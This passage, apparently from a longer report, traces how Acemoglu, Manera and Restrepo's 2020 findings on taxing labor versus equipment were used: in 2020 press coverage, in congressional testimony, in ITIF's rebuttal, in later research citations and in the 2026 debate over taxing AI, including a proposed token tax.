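Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang reported a less reassuring result in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (2019). In Zwick's summary, firms that bought more equipment in response to depreciation incentives hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. This is closer to the displacement Acemoglu and colleagues describe, and it shows how a rise in total employment can hide losses for one group. It is also hard to reconcile with the gains for production workers in the Census data. Zwick thought the evidence as a whole suggested that investment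 and employment rise together, but he wanted more research on whether the incentives promote automation.

Higher employment doesn't by itself contradict the 2020 paper, because capital tax cuts also create jobs in its simulations, though fewer than labor tax cuts of the same cost. None of these studies tests that comparison. Watson cites a Tax Foundation simulation in which permanent bonus depreciation and immediate deductions for research create 230,000 jobs, but he doesn't compare them with a labor tax cut of equal cost either. Comparisons between counties or plants also can't fully show the effect on the whole country, since some of the new workers may have come from places that benefited less.

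Neither the county study nor the plant study found a gain in wages, contrary to what defenders of expensing would expect. Watson argues that investment benefits workers through higher wages, and Michel cites a review suggesting that 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent.

Zwick also looked at whether the manufacturing industries most exposed to automation had lost the most jobs. Between 1993 and 2000, only textiles and the group that includes shipbuilding and aerospace contributed to the decline in employment. Between 2000 and 2007, the losses were widespread and especially large in electronics, but only weakly related to automation. Zwick found much stronger evidence for trade and offshoring as causes, and suggested that bonus depreciation might even have slowed offshoring by rewarding investment in the United States.

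### Do relative taxes change automation?

At the Brookings conference, Olivier Blanchard had noted the lack of direct evidence that the tax on capital relative to labor changes how much firms automate. These studies provide only part of that evidence. They show that firms buy more equipment when the tax on it falls, but most count all equipment, whether it replaces workers or helps them, and none examines a change in labor taxes. Tuzel and Zhang come closest to providing the missing evidence, because they show a change in the kinds of workers firms employ.

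Blanchard had suggested comparing countries. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, had data on 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016 that might have allowed this, but they mainly studied the reverse question of how automation affects tax revenue. Before 2008, the spread of robots coincided with lower total revenue and a shift from taxes on capital to taxes on goods. Information technology shifted revenue from capital taxes to labor taxes without changing the total. After 2008, they found no effect of either technology on taxation.

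On Blanchard's question, Hötte and colleagues found no evidence that tax changes had driven excessive automation in Europe. Tax rates on labor and capital had stayed roughly constant in most of the countries over the previous decade, while robots and information technology spread in different patterns. This suggests that automation can advance without a growing tax advantage. Because the rates barely moved, however, the finding can't show how firms would respond to a growing advantage, and it doesn't rule out a constant tax bias against labor. Hötte and colleagues also caution that their rates, which divide tax revenue by the potential tax base, are not directly comparable with the US figures.

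They describe one study closer to the question. Süssmuth and coauthors (2020) attributed part of the shift in US income toward capital to tax reforms between 1974 and 2008, and argued that relative taxes also affect the use of robots.

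## Who used the findings, from the 2020 press to the 2026 AI tax debate

Most people who used the 2020 paper took only its comparison of US tax rates, about 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on machines. The 5 percent figure covers only equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform. Some left out those limits, and others cited the paper in support of taxes it never analyzed.

### The first reports

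Bonus depreciation was the main target from the start. In his March 2020 Brookings summary, David Skidmore emphasized letting firms deduct less of a machine's cost up front. Acemoglu told Brookings that this would leave automation decisions to private firms while removing "artificial incentives" to adopt machines that were not worth having. Skidmore reported Acemoglu and his colleagues' estimate of the labor tax as above 28.5 percent, although the range in their conference draft began at 25.5 percent.

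The economist Timothy Taylor discussed the draft that month on his blog, Conversable Economist. He quoted the tax rates with their qualifications and illustrated the argument with a company choosing between training its employees and buying equipment to replace many of them. Like Lawrence Katz at the conference, he doubted that a tax could easily separate automation that replaces workers from automation that helps them in practice. Taylor still thought the distinction worth investigating, because it avoided treating automation as always good or always bad.

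### Testimony to Congress

In *Written Testimony* for a House Budget Committee hearing on September 10, Acemoglu (2020) reproduced the paper's chart of effective tax rates and credited it to all three authors. He named the tax code last among three causes of excessive automation, after the business model of a few large technology companies, which he considered the main cause, and shrinking government support for research. He wrote that correcting the taxes on capital and labor would "go a long way" but would not be enough by itself.

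In writing, he described the tax on software and equipment as "close to zero", but in the U.S. House of Representatives transcript he put it at about 5 percent. Both times he gave the rate twenty years earlier as around 15 percent. The paper's estimate for 2000 is about 20 percent, so he understated the fall.

Brendan Boyle, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, asked how Congress could treat labor and capital equally, and suggested taxing capital gains as ordinary income. Acemoglu acknowledged that economists disagree, and that some want little or no tax on capital, but explained why automation had changed his view of that position. The case for taxing capital lightly would be stronger if every machine needed a human operator, because more spending on machines would also raise demand for workers, but machines that work without operators weaken that case.

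He recommended starting with the depreciation allowances, which Congress had often introduced as temporary measures in recessions and never fully reversed. He also wanted Congress to look at businesses that avoid the corporate tax by choosing a different legal status. He said payroll tax cuts could wait because of the deficit. He did not propose an automation tax.

Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who testified at the same hearing, made a point very close to the paper's central one but did not cite the paper. She said that a firm that finds a worker and a machine equally costly will choose the machine, while society also cares about the job. To address this, she proposed public research on technology that helps workers, not a change in taxes.

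On November 12, 2020, the House Budget Committee's Democrats published a report on the hearing, *With Smart Federal Policies and Investments, Artificial Intelligence Can Transform Our Economy*. It is the clearest official use of the findings. The report correctly gives the tax on equipment and software as 10 percent before the 2017 reform and 5 percent after it. It also repeats Acemoglu's advice to close business tax loopholes and broaden the tax base for capital, and suggests that a better balance could raise employment "by as much as 4 percent".

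That last figure is the paper's central estimate, not its maximum. It comes from a simulation that starts with a 10 percent tax on capital, so it does not measure the gain from ending a 5 percent rate. The report also makes its own argument that automation will reduce federal revenue because the United States taxes capital less than labor. The 2020 paper compares tax systems that raise the same revenue, so it offers little support for that argument, which became prominent in the AI tax debate of 2026.

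The House Budget Committee published the report with a notice that the committee's Democratic caucus had not reviewed or approved it.

### How the 5 percent figure changed

The brief brought a second round of coverage in the autumn. In October, Bloomberg Businessweek (2020) reported that the tax on "capital" had fallen to around 5 percent. It counted buildings as capital, as did Brown's article for MIT's Sloan business school. Another Sloan piece, *Are U.S. Companies Overinvesting in Automation*, avoided the problem by giving no rates, and noted that the low tax applied especially to software and equipment. It quoted Barbara Dyer, a lecturer at the school, who asked whether the country had meant to put investment in capital ahead of investment in people.

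| Source | What the 5 percent covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Conversable Economist, March 2020 | Software and equipment | After the 2017 reform |
| Acemoglu's spoken testimony, September 2020 | Software and equipment | Now |
| Bloomberg Businessweek, October 2020 | Capital, including buildings | Recent years |
| MIT News, October 2020 | Equipment and software | Now |
| Brown, 2020 | Equipment, software and buildings | 2000s and 2010s |
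| House Budget Committee, November 2020 | Equipment and software | After the 2017 reform |

The broader versions are wrong by a wide margin for commercial buildings, which still face a rate of about 22 percent. Acemoglu told Bloomberg Businessweek that a good first step would be to raise taxes on all kinds of capital to around the rate on labor. That would change little for commercial buildings, and nearly all of the increase would fall on equipment, software and the other assets that firms can now deduct immediately.

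Bloomberg Businessweek also wrote that the tax code "practically forces" companies to spend money on machines that kill jobs. The evidence on costs does not support wording that strong, because expensing changes the cost of using a machine so little that it might tip a close decision but would rarely force one.

Press accounts tended to give Acemoglu most of the credit. Bloomberg Businessweek called him the lead author, although the three names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in economics. In his spoken testimony, Acemoglu called the tax estimates "my own research". He gave the interviews and the testimony, while Manera appears in the 2020 coverage only as a coauthor.

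### ITIF's rebuttal

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, attacked the brief on October 5 in *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), which lists 18 objections and calls the brief part of a "neo-Luddite reaction". Several objections concern who bears the payroll tax and how quickly firms can deduct wages, points that Adam Michel of the Cato Institute made again in 2026.

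The most serious charge is that the brief rests on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work. The passage ITIF quotes as evidence does not contain this assumption. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo explain there that automation takes tasks away from workers but also lowers a firm's costs, which leads the firm to expand and hire more people. Employment falls only if the displacement is larger than the expansion. The amount of work is not fixed in the paper's model either, since even capital tax cuts create jobs in its simulations.

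The quoted passage leaves out ITIF's point that when machines made food cheaper, consumers had more to spend on other things, and displaced farm workers found jobs producing them. But this depends on automation making goods much cheaper. A checkout machine that saves a shop almost nothing gives customers little extra to spend, so it creates few jobs to replace the ones it ends. Farm machinery saved a great deal of labor and money, so it is a poor test of so-so automation.

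ITIF denies that so-so automation could be widespread, arguing that companies that kept buying unproductive machines would lose business to their rivals. But these machines save their owners a little money, and a firm does not lose business by ignoring lost tax revenue or a worker's lost earnings.

ITIF and Acemoglu also drew opposite conclusions from slow productivity growth. ITIF argued that automation could not be excessive when productivity growth and investment were so weak. Acemoglu had cited slow productivity growth in his testimony as a possible sign of too much automation of the wrong kind. Slow growth is compatible with either explanation.

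Some of the other objections are stronger. The brief uses self-checkout as an example of poor automation because shoppers scan their groceries more slowly than cashiers do. ITIF replied that a fair comparison would include the time shoppers spend waiting for a cashier. The brief also suggests that owners of capital used their political influence to win lower taxes. ITIF asked why, if that were so, Congress had abolished the investment tax credit in 1986.

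ITIF cited Jason Furman and Peter Orszag, two former Obama administration officials, who attributed the decline in the labor share to income from housing rather than from productive capital. If they are right, automation accounts for less of the decline. The paper's finding that labor bears too much tax would still stand, because its test does not rely on the history of the labor share.

ITIF would tax machinery less than buildings because it thinks investment in machinery benefits other companies and the wider economy. James Poterba had mentioned similar benefits at the Brookings conference. Large enough benefits could justify a low tax on equipment even in the 2020 paper's framework, but ITIF did not estimate their size.

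Acemoglu debated ITIF's president, Rob Atkinson, on November 12, the day the House report came out. According to the summary of ITIF's *Is the United States Tax System Favoring Excessive Automation?*, Atkinson argued that automation does not cause joblessness and that taxing automation, including AI, would hurt American competitiveness and wage growth.

Other opponents of robot taxes disagreed less with the paper than ITIF did. Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, pointed to evidence that firms adopting robots add more jobs than those that do not. But he wanted policymakers to address the gap between taxes on capital and labor, which Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also prefer to an automation tax. The Bloomberg columnist Noah Smith thought robot taxes would make American manufacturers less competitive, and favored wealth taxes, a basic income and a larger safety net.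 These similarities do not show that either writer relied on the paper.

### Citations by researchers

By May 12, 2026, the economics index EconPapers had counted 34 citations of Acemoglu and colleagues' working paper. A separate count showed 5 citations of their journal article in September 2025. Adding the two could count some works twice. EconPapers concentrates on economics, so it misses many citations in law and computer science.

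IDEAS, a related index, lists about 20 separate works that cite Acemoglu and colleagues. Roughly half concern taxation, and the rest cover subjects including pensions, minimum wages and the mechanization of Indian farms. Minouche Shafik cited the paper in an essay calling for a new social contract. Katya Klinova and Anton Korinek cited it in "AI and Shared Prosperity" in 2021, well before the current debate about AI taxes.

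The 2020 paper has had a modest influence on research on taxes and automation. A few citing authors engaged with its central claim, including Hötte and colleagues and Curtis and colleagues, whose findings gave it little support. Ryota Nakatani's 2026 paper with Miyamoto does not cite the 2020 paper, but two of Nakatani's earlier papers do.

### The 2026 debate over taxing AI

The fullest recent use of the findings was MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*, published on October 22, 2026. It presented the 2020 estimates as current rates, with labor taxed at 25.5 percent "today" and software and equipment at 5 percent. It argued that politicians who want to tax AI developers, or companies that replace workers with AI, should first notice that existing taxes already reward replacement. Restrepo has a profile at the center, so the post is not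 evidence that the findings had persuaded outsiders.

The 5 percent rate is old but happens to be close to official estimates for the period since the 2025 tax law. It was too low for the years just before the law, when bonus depreciation was shrinking. The labor rate has not been checked against official estimates.

The MIT Stone Center presents the paper's simulated employment gains as the result of changing "the current system", but the simulations start from the tax rates of the 2010s, not from the 5 percent that the center describes as today's rate. The gains from today's rate could be larger, but the published simulations do not cover that case.

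The estimates are also hard to apply to AI because they describe equipment and software that a firm owns, while many companies rent AI and pay for what they use. Athey told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2020 that companies were doing the same with cloud computing. A firm that pays a subscription has nothing to depreciate and deducts the fee immediately, as it does wages. Bonus depreciation still helps the company that owns the data center, and some of that benefit may reach customers through lower prices. The taxes on a worker's pay remain, so AI may still have a tax advantage, but that advantage does not necessarily equal the gap between 25.5 and 5 percent.

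Researchers at Oxford used the paper to support a different policy. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) proposed studying a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it charged. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also collect revenue.

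Irwin and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the claim that governments treat foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as chatbots, as capital even though the models do work usually done by people. The researchers use none of the paper's tax rates and do not adopt its automation tax. The paper supports their premise only in a general way, because it measured taxes on equipment and software as a whole, before the term "foundation model" came into use.

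The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose could raise revenue from consumers without making companies any less likely to automate jobs. It would apply only to final consumption, so a business that bought a chatbot to serve other businesses would pay nothing. That protects investment, but it largely exempts the companies whose choice between workers and machines concerned Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo.

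A token tax avoids one weakness of the automation tax. A tax office would have to count tokens rather than judge whether a person could have done the task nearly as well. Counting tokens is still hard, because companies could underreport their use or run their own models out of sight. Irwin and colleagues concede that auditors do not yet have a reliable way to check the count without access to the model's internals. Because the tax depends only on the number of tokens, it also treats valuable and so-so uses of AI alike.

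Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, covered many of the same topics without citing Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo. For the idea that taxes should not favor machines over workers, they relied on older work, including a 2018 article by Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider. That idea predates the 2020 paper, which added measured tax rates and a model of optimal rates, so a similar argument in an AI tax proposal is weak evidence that the paper influenced it.

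Faivre and Cen also describe a newer case for taxing automation, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. When a company lays off workers, those workers buy less from other companies, a loss that the first company ignores. In the 2020 argument, the loss comes instead from taxes on labor and frictions in the labor market. Correcting the tax code would not remove the problem Falk and Tsoukalas describe.

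Faivre and Cen also list political proposals that, as they describe them, would not narrow the gap between the taxes on labor and equipment. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give the public a share in large AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, financed by technology firms, for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax that takes data centers' energy use into account, and Virginia lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity data centers use. In 2025, Congress made permanent the depreciation deduction that Acemoglu had urged it to reverse.
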